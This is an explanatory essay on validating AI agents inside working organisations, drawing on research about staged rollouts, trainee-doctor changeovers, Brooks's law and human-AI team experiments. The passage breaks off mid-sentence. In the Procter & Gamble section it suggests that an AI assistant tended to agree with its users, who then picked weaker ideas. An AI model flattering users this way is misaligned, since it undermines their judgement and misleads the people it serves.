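# Adding AI Systems to Working Organisations: Value, Damage, Validation and Staged Rollout

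## Why a new agent must be tested in the system it joins

A socio-technical system is a set of people, machines, rules and routines that depend on one another to do a job. Hospitals, software companies and city traffic are examples. These systems constantly take in new members, such as junior doctors, new programmers and, increasingly, AI systems that read scans, write code or drive. Each newcomer changes how the rest of the system behaves, so it can still do damage after passing every test it took alone.

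Agent here means a person or an AI system that makes decisions or takes actions within such a system. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) sets out several narrower meanings, from the textbook notion of a program that pursues goals under its own control to the legal one of somebody who acts on another's behalf. The broad sense is convenient because it covers both software and trainees, with whom organisations have far more experience.

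A component test evaluates the agent by itself, for example with an examination or a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with known answers). Validation in place checks that the existing system still does its job well and safely with the new agent in it. For a model that reads chest X-rays, a component test measures the share of stored images it labels correctly. Validation in place has to check whether the radiology department now misses fewer tumours, how long patients wait, and whether radiologists still carefully examine the images the model has marked as clear.

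Organisations usually validate an agent in place through a staged rollout. In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the agent runs on live cases and its output is recorded, but nobody acts on it. Next, a few users work with the agent, or it receives a small share of live traffic (software engineers call this a canary release). The rollout then extends to a wider group and finally to full use. Before each step, the rollout must pass a gate, which is a set of written conditions. A stop rule sets out in advance what will halt or reverse the rollout, and rollback returns the system to its state before the change. Monitoring, which measures both the agent and the whole system, continues after full deployment.

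### Origins of the idea

The term "socio-technical" came out of British coal mining. Around 1949, productivity in the newly nationalised industry was not keeping up with mechanisation, miners were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist of the Tavistock Institute in London investigated with Ken Bamforth, a former miner. Their 1951 paper dealt with the "longwall" method, in which men and machines work along one very long face of coal. Trist (1981) later recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that small groups had once handled the whole cycle of work themselves. The longwall method split that cycle into single-task jobs, each done by one man, and left supervisors to coordinate them. In one Yorkshire seam, Bamforth had found miners who had gone back to self-managing groups with modern equipment, and their output was high and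 their absenteeism low.

The institute's later fieldwork measured this. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall units that used the same cutting technology in the same seam at neighbouring pits. One had 38 men in 14 separately paid groups, each responsible for a single task. The other had 41 men who shared one pay packet and rotated through the jobs. In the divided unit, the men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving some of it for the next group, who did not much mind digging it out because they were paid extra for it. Groups in this unit spent about a quarter of all time at the face on work that another group had made for them. The divided unit reached 67% of its estimated potential output and had 20.0% absence, while the shared unit reached 95% and had 8.2% absence.

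This comparison covered only two units, the researchers estimated the potential output themselves, and the divided unit also had worse haulage, which accounts for some of the gap. But Trist reports 25% higher output in another comparison, where the faces differed only in how the men organised their work. No test of the cutting machine would have detected these differences, because the machine was the same in both places.

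The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in automated factories and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but this makes the person worse at both jobs. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a year watching a screen may perform like a beginner when taking over, just when a fault means the plant needs better control than usual. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. A very reliable controller can therefore make its human backup less capable.

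A system can fail even when every part works as specified. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced an expected burst of spurious signals. The onboard software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system and has no meaning for a part in isolation. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but the same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another.

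### How a good score and a bad result can go together

Suppose an insurer adds an AI system that drafts decisions on claims. Clerks approve the drafts and the finance department pays. The system has done very well on a benchmark of old claims, but there are several ways the office could still end up worse off.

The clerks used to read the whole file, but now they read the draft and check the file only if the draft looks odd. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe the same effect in hiring, where a ranking model influences reviewers through its scores and the order in which applications appear on the screen, especially when the reviewers are short of time. Handing a task to AI can also create new sub-tasks for people, as Herrmann (2026) notes in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered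 AI*. A benchmark tests the agent without the clerks, so it cannot measure these changes.

Errors can also spread from one step to the next. Benthall and Clark calculate that a system that is right 90% of the time on each step gets a four-step sequence right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), assuming that errors are independent and nobody catches one on the way. How far an error spreads depends on the receiving system. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "tight coupling" for systems in which a change in one part quickly affects the others. The designers of air traffic control deliberately made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. At the same error rate, the insurer would lose more money if it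 paid claims within seconds of approval than if it waited a week, because the delay gives somebody a chance to notice a bad claim.

Supervision also takes time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

The agent will also meet cases that the benchmark did not contain. An insurer's own contracts, customers and unwritten habits are mostly private, so they are missing from the general data that developers use to train and test a model. They also change over time, as does the model when its supplier updates it. Little research examines whether a validation stays good through such changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classifies 105 of 262 papers on validating AI agents as mainly about behaviour and only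 14 as mainly about whether a validation stays good over time, though these counts do not measure the papers' quality.

The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two working alone. In one case the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed six clinical settings and found the same pattern in all of them. Clinicians with the model did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone. In a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, however, the pair did better than either alone.

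In the clinical results, adding the human lowered accuracy on these tasks, which is evidence against treating human review as a safety measure with no downside. The separate scores of the person and the model are a poor guide to the score of the two together. The results don't show that a hospital should remove the clinician, whose job includes much more than reading the image, and a department without clinicians would be another new system to validate.

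### Adding up the net effect

The effects above fit into one sum:

$$\text{net effect} = C + \Delta O - S - D$$

*C* is the agent's own contribution. Δ*O* is the change in everybody else's output, which can be positive or negative. *S* is the cost of supervision. *D* is the expected damage, which is the number of tasks multiplied by the chance of a serious failure on each and by the cost of one failure. A component test gives some information about *C* and a little about *D*.

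Say the insurer's system handles 1,000 claims a month and saves $20 on each, which makes $20,000. Review takes $10,000 worth of staff time. On one claim in 10,000 the system makes a mistake that costs $150,000, so the expected damage is $15 a claim, or $15,000 a month. If nobody else's output changes, then

$$20{,}000 + 0 - 10{,}000 - 15{,}000 = -5{,}000$$

and the insurer loses $5,000 a month on an agent that avoids serious error 99.99% of the time. If the finance department also spends 100 hours a month, at $50 an hour, on repairing muddled drafts, Δ*O* is −$5,000 and the loss doubles.

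The insurer would have trouble noticing that the agent loses money on average. A $150,000 mistake happens about once in ten months, so in roughly nine months out of ten the insurer records a profit of $10,000. The agent breaks even at one serious failure in 15,000 claims. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the insurer would need about 45,000 claims in a row without a serious failure, which would take almost four years at this volume. It is much easier to reduce the cost of each failure. If a payment limit keeps any single loss to $50,000, expected damage falls to $5,000 a month and the agent earns $5,000 a month at the same error rate.

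The terms also depend on each other. Cutting review lowers *S* but probably raises *D*, and review by people who have stopped paying attention costs as much as attentive review. The sum also converts every outcome to money and averages the results, which is tolerable for insurance claims but much less so for injuries or a loss large enough to bankrupt the firm.

Estimating *C* and Δ*O* takes a comparison that the insurer does not automatically have, because it only sees the office with the agent in it. Khosravi and Huo propose to buy the missing comparison in small amounts: redo some tasks with the human alone and some with the agent alone, choose them at random, and record the probability of each choice. The workflow stays only if it beats both alternatives. Their method first predicts how each alternative would have done on every task, then uses the redone tasks to correct the predictions.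 If a task had a 0.2 chance of a replay, its correction counts five times, to stand in for the similar tasks that nobody redid. With a fixed budget, the best probability for a task is proportional (within limits) to

$$\frac{1}{d}\sqrt{\frac{s}{c}}$$

where *s* measures how hard the missing outcome is to predict, *c* is the cost of a replay, and *d* is the workflow's average lead over that alternative beyond the required margin. A weight, which the method also calculates, shifts replays towards whichever comparison is harder to settle. So the money goes where the answer is uncertain and the race is close. So far the evidence for the method comes from synthetic data and one partly synthetic X-ray study, and simpler sampling can do better when the two comparisons are about equally hard. There is a further difficulty, which follows from Bainbridge's point about skills. The clerk who redoes a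 claim alone may have spent months working beside the agent, and may no longer be as good as the clerks were before it came.

### Why simulation is not enough

Live testing exposes people to harm by making patients or customers part of an experiment on a system that may not work. Benchmarks and simulators hurt nobody and cost less, so why not use only those until the agent is good enough?

An agent that fails a component test should go no further, and the cheap tests should come first because they remove bad candidates before anyone depends on them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues for testing people and AI together, but it still supports standalone tests and says self-driving cars absolutely need them. It recommends cheaper substitutes for team tests during development, and tests with real participants once a system is close to deployment.

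Simulation is not enough because a simulator contains only what its builders thought of. Bainbridge recommends simulators for practice on rare events, but also points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Likewise, a simulated clerk skims drafts only if a programmer expected clerks to skim. Holmes and colleagues recommend that, before testing anything, an organisation sort its questions into those it can answer from the model's output and those that need observation on the job. The second group probably includes whether staff rely on the tool too much or spend the time it saves on rework. An organisation that skips the live trial in effect runs it on all its customers at once, probably without a comparison group.

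Staging keeps the remaining exposure small. If the insurer starts with 50 claims a month instead of 1,000, expected damage is $750 a month and the chance of a $150,000 mistake in any month is about one in 200. Fifty claims are enough to see how long review takes, whether the clerks still open the files and what extra work the finance department gets. A silent trial exposes people even less, but it cannot show how the clerks will respond because nobody acts on the output. A failure that happens once in 10,000 claims will almost certainly not appear among the first 50. The insurer has to guard against it with the payment limit, by working out beforehand what could go wrong, and by monitoring long after the rollout ends.

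## Human newcomers: trainee doctors and new employees

Most of the new agents that organisations take on are people, and researchers have been measuring the effects of their arrival in hospitals since 1989. In most industries newcomers arrive throughout the year, but teaching hospitals replace a large share of their junior doctors at about the same time, in July in the United States and in August in Britain. Americans call the feared result of this changeover the "July effect", and the British call it the "August killing season".

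### The yearly changeover of trainee doctors

In *July Effect*, Young, Ranji and colleagues (2011) use "cohort turnover" to mean many workers leaving and a similar number arriving at the same time. In the United States, the yearly changeover of trainee doctors involves more than 100,000 people. Besides the newcomers' inexperience, hospitals have to deal with the breakup of established teams. The departing doctors also take their unwritten knowledge of the hospital with them, and many of the trainees who stay move up into roles that are new to them too.

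Their systematic review covered 39 studies that compared the changeover with another period or another group of patients. Of the 27 that looked at deaths, only six found an increase, but these were five of the 11 better studies and one of the 16 weaker ones. The better studies allowed for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, and most also had a comparison group, such as hospitals without trainees. In the better studies that found an increase, the relative risk of death rose by 4.3% to 12%, or the odds ratio was between 1.08 and 1.34 (1 means no difference). If 2.7% of patients normally die, a 4.3% increase means about one extra death per 1,000 patients. Young and colleagues concluded that deaths do rise, but the studies were too different to pool and they declined to say by how much.

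Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *Reassessing the July Effect*, reviewed 113 studies and reached the opposite conclusion. Of those studies, 92 reported no evidence of an effect. Pooling the 49 studies with usable data on deaths gave an odds ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.05). Leaving out the weakest studies raised it only to 1.02.

They also analysed readmissions within 30 days, using almost six million US hospital stays for seven conditions. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the seasonal change at teaching hospitals with the seasonal change at hospitals without trainees. None of the seven conditions showed a July effect. For pneumonia, the odds of readmission at teaching hospitals were 9% higher in July and August than in the rest of the year, but they were 12% higher at hospitals without trainees, so the rise at teaching hospitals is not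 evidence of a July effect.

Part of the disagreement comes from small studies. Young and colleagues calculated that detecting a 10% difference in deaths takes about 48,000 patients, and about half of the studies in their review came from a single site. Many of the studies that found no effect therefore had little chance of detecting one. Even nationwide data can be too sparse for a single condition. *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* reports an odds ratio of 1.10 for deaths from bleeding in the upper gut and presents this as evidence that the turnover adds no risk. The interval runs from 0.86 to 1.40, so a substantial increase is still possible.

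The season can also hide an effect. More people die in winter, so July looks safer when compared with the rest of the year. In Zogg and colleagues' pooled analysis, studies that made this comparison found slightly fewer deaths at the start of the academic year (a ratio of 0.96), which probably reflects the season more than the skill of new doctors. Averages also hide differences between patients. One British study found that the odds of death after complex heart operations were 30% higher during the changeover, but found no increase after simple bypass surgery.

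The two reviews' results are closer than their conclusions suggest, because an increase of 4.3% lies inside Zogg and colleagues' interval. The average increase in deaths is probably between 0 and 5%, and it may be larger in complex care. New doctors are surely less capable than the ones they replace, so the rest of the hospital must provide most of the protection. Zogg and colleagues suggest that senior staff watch more closely, nurses help with coordination, and the trainees themselves are more careful or have little direct access to patients at first. The effects found were mostly on efficiency. Hospitals may be keeping *D*, the expected damage, low by increasing *S*, supervision. This is hard to check because 24 of the 39 studies in the 2011 review did not describe the supervision well enough.

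If supervision is what protects patients, the risky period may come later, when supervision loosens. *A Nationwide Study of the "July Effect" Concerning Postpartum Hemorrhage*, which used US data from 2018, found that the odds of heavy bleeding after childbirth at teaching hospitals were highest in October to December, a few months after the changeover. One suggested reason is that trainees have more autonomy by then. That explanation is a guess, and the data cover only one year and one specialty, but the finding is a reason to keep measuring after the first weeks have gone well.

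### How medicine widens a trainee's independence

Medical schools and hospitals increasingly organise this loosening around "entrustable professional activities", a concept that the medical educator Olle ten Cate has done much to develop. An entrustable activity is a unit of work that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is competent enough, such as caring for a healthy newborn. According to *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities*, each activity requires several competencies at once, which makes it a better thing to assess than the separate competencies. ten Cate (2013), in *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities*, describes the purpose as deciding how much supervision a trainee needs. The usual scale has five levels:

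1. The trainee may only watch.
2. The trainee does the work under direct supervision.
3. The trainee does the work under indirect supervision, with help close by.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises more junior colleagues.

The permission applies to one activity at a time, so a trainee may work alone with healthy newborns while still needing a supervisor for chronically ill children. Programmes adapt the scale. For example, *Development of entrustable professional activities for family medicine in South Africa* defines three of its levels by whether the supervisor is next to the trainee, elsewhere in the building, or off-site but available.

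Committees usually make the formal decisions. In the US paediatric programmes covered by *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, clinical competency committees reported each resident's level for each activity twice a year. The South African committees work from a portfolio of the trainee's assessments, and one of the first things they check is whether it has enough entries to support a decision. Some programmes also write down the potential risks if the trainee fails. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, from occupational therapy, specifies these risks, the sources of evidence for the decision, and a date on which the permission expires.

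Supervisors make many entrustment decisions between these meetings, when they decide on the spot whether to join a trainee in the room. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* notes that supervisors often make such decisions implicitly and that the needs of the service often guide their choices. So a trainee on a busy ward can get more independence than a committee would have allowed.

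### Whether this protects patients

There is little direct evidence on whether entrustable activities make care safer. Czeskleba, Holzhausen and Peters (2019), in *Patient safety during final-year clerkships*, asked 11 physicians in focus groups whether they could, and so collected opinions but no patient outcomes. Larger studies have tested whether supervisors' ratings predict doctors' later performance, which ratings must at least do if a gate is to be based on them.

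Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, followed 327 newly qualified vascular surgeons through 4,213 aortic aneurysm repairs. US programmes rate their trainees from 1 to 5, where 4 means ready for unsupervised practice. Among surgeons from programmes with an average rating of 3.5, a rating one point higher was associated with half the odds of a major complication (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.26 to 0.95). At programmes with averages of 3.75 and above, ratings were not significantly related to major complications. Smith and colleagues think the low-scoring programmes may have been more wary of grade inflation and used the whole scale. If so, using ratings as a gate depends on assessors being willing to give low ones.

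Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, found that doctors with higher ratings for professionalism and communication scored 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher on patient surveys. They describe conflicting studies on whether ratings are linked to complications and deaths, including one of general surgeons that found no link. All of these doctors had finished training, so the data cannot show how many patients the programmes protected by holding trainees back.

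England tested a safeguard directly. An earlier study had found 6% higher odds of early death among emergency patients admitted on the first Wednesday in August, when new doctors start, than among those admitted on the last Wednesday in July. In response, from 2012 the National Health Service required new graduates to spend at least four days shadowing the doctor they were replacing. Shadowing resembles a silent trial, except that it is meant to teach the newcomer rather than test them.

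Balinskaite, Bottle and Aylin (2021), in *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality*, compared these two Wednesdays in every year from 2003 to 2019, covering 644,018 admissions and 7,612 deaths. The odds of death were 3% higher on the August Wednesday before the programme began and 6% higher afterwards, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ratio of the later odds ratio to the earlier one was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.13. That interval includes both 1, which would mean the programme had no effect, and 0.97, the approximate ratio if shadowing had completely removed the original 3% increase, so the study could not distinguish between these outcomes.

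More supervision is not necessarily better either. *Doctors-in-training support strategy from incident report point of view* cites a finding that more direct supervision by senior doctors did not significantly reduce medical errors, and it warns that too much may hold back trainees' competence and so harm later patients. The case for entrustment rests mainly on the argument that a mistake does less harm when somebody is there to catch it. That seems right, but nobody has shown how many patients entrustment saves. Psychiatric News (2011) reported that Young and colleagues also suggested staggering the start dates, so that trainees would arrive gradually rather than all at once.

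### The cost of one harmful employee

Trainee doctors do damage mostly through inexperience, which is temporary, but *Toxic Workers* (Housman and Minor, 2015) studied newcomers who do damage through their conduct. The data covered more than 50,000 workers at 11 firms, all in hourly front-line service jobs, according to HR Dive. Housman and Minor defined a toxic worker as one who harms the organisation's property or people, and they counted workers as toxic if the firm dismissed them for such harm, including theft, fraud, bullying and sexual harassment. About 5% of the workers met this test, Human Resources Online reported.

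Avoiding one toxic worker saved a firm an estimated $12,489, while a worker in the top 1% for productivity was worth $5,303 more than an average one. The $12,489 covers only the cost of replacing colleagues who quit because of the toxic worker, and leaves out lawsuits, regulatory penalties and lower morale (Zillman, 2015, *Don't Focus on Hiring a Superstar. Just Avoid Toxic Workers*).

It is easy to read too much into this comparison, because it sets one avoided toxic worker against one top-1% hire. Only about one worker in 20 is toxic, so a perfect screening test would save about $624 per hire (5% of $12,489). A firm that filled every vacancy with a top-1% worker would gain $5,303 per hire. Screening can still be the better choice if top workers are hard to find and expensive to keep. Housman and Minor's conclusion about profits relies on the assumption that avoiding a toxic worker costs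 no more than finding and keeping a top one.

Dismissal is also an imperfect measure of harm because it excludes toxic workers whom the firm did not catch or did not want to lose. Toxic workers tended to be more productive than their peers, and Minor told the Harvard Gazette (*Beware of those toxic co-workers*, 2015) that managers may overlook bad behaviour when somebody meets all the productivity targets. A firm that measures only *C*, the newcomer's own contribution, would rate such a person highly and miss the losses in Δ*O*, the change in everybody else's output.

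Housman and Minor also found that people who worked with toxic colleagues were more likely to be dismissed later. A bad manager could produce the same pattern by driving several people in one team to misbehave. *Is Fraud Contagious?*, a study of US financial advisers, addresses this problem by using mergers between firms, which gave advisers co-workers they had not chosen. It compares branches of the same merged firm and finds that co-workers influence whether an adviser commits misconduct. Will Gerken, one of its co-authors, said in Marketplace's *How one shady employee can poison the workplace* (2018) that someone exposed to an offending colleague is about 40% more likely to commit misconduct.

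### Brooks's law

A competent and honest newcomer can also slow a team down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, added programmers when the project fell behind and later concluded that this had delayed it further. From this experience he drew the rule now known as Brooks's law, published in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

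One reason is training. Suppose five programmers have four weeks of work left. A sixth joins, takes three weeks to learn the project, and uses half of one colleague's time while learning. The newcomer then contributes one week of work, but training them has taken up a week and a half of the colleague's time, so the project finishes late. With eight weeks left, the newcomer would contribute five weeks of work for the same amount of training. The break-even point is four and a half weeks before the deadline.

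The other reason is communication. In a team of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of channels is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Five people have 10 communication channels, one for each pair, and six people have 15, so 20% more staff means 50% more channels. If each pair talks for half an hour a week, each channel takes one hour of working time, half an hour from each person. The sixth person then adds 40 hours of capacity and five hours of talk, a net gain of 35 hours. The 41st person adds 40 hours of capacity and 40 hours of talk, so the group gains no working time. Similar arithmetic applies to groups of AI agents that have to coordinate.

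Real teams avoid most of this by not having everybody talk to everybody. If a project splits cleanly into modules, a newcomer needs to know only one of them and a few colleagues. The law also fails for work that divides easily, such as cleaning hotel rooms, and for people who join early, already know the code or take on a separate job such as testing. Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". Steve McConnell, another writer on software engineering, objected in 1999 that it applies only to the final phase of a project, and that managers often don't know whether they have reached that phase. A project that seems to have four weeks left may have six months left, which gives extra staff time to become useful.

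### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People who join an organisation differ from one another much more than copies of an AI model do. If two clerks each miss 2% of forged invoices, and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss about one forgery in 2,500. Two copies of one model may miss the same 2%, so the second check would add almost nothing. Misconduct among the financial advisers spread through contact, which takes time and gives a manager some chance to intervene, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy from the first day. However, a developer who finds the fault can correct all the copies at once, which isn't possible with 100,000 trainee doctors.

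Software also changes more suddenly than people do. A trainee who handled 50 births well last month is nearly the same person this month, so the portfolio is still good evidence. When a supplier replaces a model overnight, part of the system's record belongs to a version no longer in use, as if no experienced trainees stayed on after the July changeover. Permissions that expire, as in the occupational therapy example, would make sense here if they ended with each new version. But the organisation can test the new version on thousands of stored cases before using it and, unlike a hospital after a changeover, can bring back the old one if it has kept it.

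The third difference is accountability. In *Entrustment as Assessment*, ten Cate describes entrustment as recognising a trainee's ability, right and duty to act. An AI system may have the ability, and an organisation can give it permission, but the duty stays with people. A doctor can lose a licence, face a lawsuit or lose the respect of colleagues, and Minor argues that removing a toxic worker also deters others. Withdrawing an AI system does not deter the next one. The firm, or the employee who signs off the system's work, has to answer for the outcome, even if that employee approves hundreds of drafts a day and has barely read them.

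## An AI player replaces a member of a human team

Brooks's law applies to newcomers who are at first less useful than their colleagues, but an AI system may be better at the job than everyone around it from the start. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) tested whether adding such a system helps by replacing a member of each small team with a stronger automated player in a laboratory experiment.

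The researchers used Dash and Dine, a game from Super Mario Party on the Nintendo Switch, in which four characters have one minute to fetch ingredients for recipes. Participants first played four rounds alone so the researchers could measure their individual skill. They then formed two-person teams, and each pair of teams made up a "firm" that shared a screen. Partners had to coordinate their fetching, and all four players had to keep their characters from colliding. In total, 110 teams played 12 rounds, and after the sixth, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams.

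Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients a round and people collected 6.4, as Kogut told Harvard Business Review in 2024. Only 3% of the people did better than the AI. If solo scores added up, two people would collect 12.8 ingredients a round, and a person with the AI would collect 13.9, about 9% more. Instead, in the first round after the AI replaced a member, teams with the AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last one. Over all six rounds, teams with the AI collected about 4% less, or three fewer ingredients per team.

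An 8% drop from 12.8 leaves about 11.8, roughly two ingredients fewer than expected from the solo scores. In the net-effect formula, the newcomer's *C* was higher than that of the person it replaced, but a negative Δ*O* outweighed this gain.

### Collisions, neighbours and skill

Part of the loss came from people getting in each other's way. When an AI replaced a teammate, players became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into teammates more often, according to Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches.

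The all-human team in the same firm also did worse in the first round after the change, although it kept both its members. Kogut calls this a spillover effect, and it accounted for half of the firm's loss. The two teams moved around the same small space, so a player who moved in unfamiliar ways disrupted everybody. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) argues for a broader spillover, in which exposure to AI changes how people speak, what they pay attention to and how they relate to each other.

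The spillover is a problem for pilots because a company would naturally give the AI to one team and use a neighbouring team as the comparison. In this study, both teams lost about the same amount in the first round, so that comparison would have shown almost no harm. The full loss was visible because the study also included firms with no AI in either team.

The less skilled the human players were, the more their team's performance fell, while teams of highly skilled players collected slightly more ingredients after gaining an AI member. Kogut therefore advises managers to pair AI with their most skilled workers. That should limit the damage, but a firm that piloted the AI on its best team, saw a small gain and then extended it to all teams would probably see losses on most of them.

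Players also disliked the AI. 84% preferred their human teammates, even though the whole team earned a bonus for performing well and a stronger partner would have helped them earn it. Teams with an AI reported lower trust, motivation and effort in surveys halfway through and at the end, and players were more suspicious of the AI after playing with it than before. The last survey came after the scores had recovered, so the dislike seems to have outlasted the loss in performance. The experiment can't show whether people coordinated badly because they distrusted the AI, or distrusted it because it kept getting in their way.

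### Would any newcomer have done the same?

When an AI replaces a team member, the team also loses a familiar partner, which could by itself lower the team's score. Comparing these teams with unchanged teams measures both effects together. Separating the effects requires a third group of teams in which a new human replaces a member.

The researchers saw this problem early. In *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019) first planned to replace one player in every firm with either an AI or another person, and predicted that the two would have different effects. This design had no unchanged teams. In October 2019 Perkowski and colleagues revised it to give a third of the firms an AI, a third a "new hire" and a third no change. The AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists record their experiments in advance, lists a planned 240 participants,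 which works out at 20 firms in each group. The abstract of an earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI* confirms that the experiment randomised both automated players and new hires.

Harvard Business Review asked Kogut whether the loss was simply the result of disruption by any newcomer, human or AI. He said that routines suffer whenever somebody leaves, but that only the AI extended the disruption to the neighbouring team. He gave no score for the new-hire teams, however, so it is impossible to say how much of the 8% loss a new human teammate would also have caused. In Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), Dell'Acqua similarly conceded that a new human teammate inevitably causes some disruption. The 8% is best treated as the loss from replacing a familiar partner with an AI, and the part due to the AI itself may be much smaller.

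It is also unclear whether people were reacting to how the AI played or to the fact that it was an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI teammate. These teams still did worse than all-human teams, especially on harder tasks. Bad play by a machine can't explain this result, but the expert may have communicated differently from an ordinary teammate. Performance did not change significantly with more sessions, whereas it recovered quickly in the Mario game.

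### What a one-minute game leaves out

The teams with an AI played together for six minutes in total. They drew level only in the last round, so nobody knows whether they would have overtaken the human teams. Dell'Acqua thinks this is possible once people have fully adapted. Judging by the solo scores, there was room for another 9%, but with more rounds, any players who resented their partner might also have put in less effort as the novelty wore off.

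The game also lacks most of what makes a new agent dangerous or expensive at work. A dropped tomato wastes one ingredient, and no rare mistake can wipe out a month of gains, so *D* is negligible. Nobody has to check the AI's work. The players can't reorganise the job around it, for example by giving it one side of the table, except through habits they develop in a few minutes. Unlike a modern AI agent, the game's AI can't tell its partner where it is going next, which is the simplest way for human colleagues to avoid a collision.

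These limits affect the size of the loss more than the basic finding. Even in a simple task with a clear score and an AI that would have beaten nearly everyone, the solo results wrongly predicted, for most teams, whether the AI would help or hurt.

### An assistant at Procter & Gamble

AI had a much better effect on office work in a field experiment that shares a researcher with the Mario study. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) recruited 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The figures below come from the journal version, which adds 15 people with incomplete surveys.

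Each participant spent a day in 2024 developing a product proposal for their own business unit. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs had an AI assistant based on GPT-4 and an hour's training in using it. Expert raters who did not know who had used AI scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

The AI assistant clearly helped people who would otherwise have worked alone. Compared with individuals without AI, individuals with AI scored about 10% higher, pairs without AI about 6% higher, and pairs with AI about 10% higher. One person with the assistant therefore did at least as well as two people without it. For pairs, adding the assistant raised scores by only about 4%, and this difference was not statistically significant. Among proposals from pairs with AI, 15% reached the top tenth, against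 9.5% for pairs without AI, but that difference could also be due to chance.

The Procter & Gamble AI was an assistant that people could consult or ignore, while the Mario AI replaced a player. This explains only part of the contrast between the results, because the Procter & Gamble study also tested replacement. It compared one person with AI to two people without it, and quality did not suffer.

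Timing probably matters more. In the game, each player has a second or two to guess where the others will go, and a wrong guess loses points immediately. In early product development, somebody can read a proposal, reject half of it and ask for another version. This leaves time to correct an agent that behaves unexpectedly, as the spacing between aircraft does in air traffic control.

The experiments differ in other ways. The Procter & Gamble pairs were mostly strangers working together for one day, so they had few shared routines for an AI to disrupt. Each pair worked separately, so the AI couldn't harm a neighbouring team. The assistant could also hold a conversation, which may be why its users reported more enthusiasm and, when working alone, less anxiety, rather than the distrust seen in the Mario teams. There are too many differences to tell from these two studies which matters most,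 but together the results make it hard to defend any general claim that AI helps or harms teams.

Even at Procter & Gamble, the assistant changed how people did the rest of their job. Participants came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The AI's ideas were good enough to make up for the worse choices, so the final proposals still improved. People with AI may have chosen worse because the assistant tended to agree with them where a colleague would have objected. They may also have judged the ideas less well because they had not worked them out themselves.

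The proposals also became much longer, from about 380 words for individuals without AI to almost 890 for those with it. In a working company somebody has to read the extra 500 words, and it may take further work to find out that an appealing proposal won't sell. The workshop lasted one day and ended with the ratings, so it did not measure this extra work. It also used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. Better models would probably improve the ideas further, but would not necessarily make people better at choosing between them.

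### The same work under a different name

Both experiments changed the work as well as people's reaction to it. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) held the work constant. It gave managers identical documents containing deliberate errors and varied the description of who had drafted them.

In an initial survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, about 23% said that their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes one company where the agent is called Kevin and people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

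About a week later, 813 of these managers completed the experiment and passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. The second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee reporting to them, and the third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee reporting to them.

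Across all 813 managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared among managers whose own organisations had AI agents on the chart. The study measured their reviewing with an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of errors found) with precision (the share of flagged passages that really were errors):

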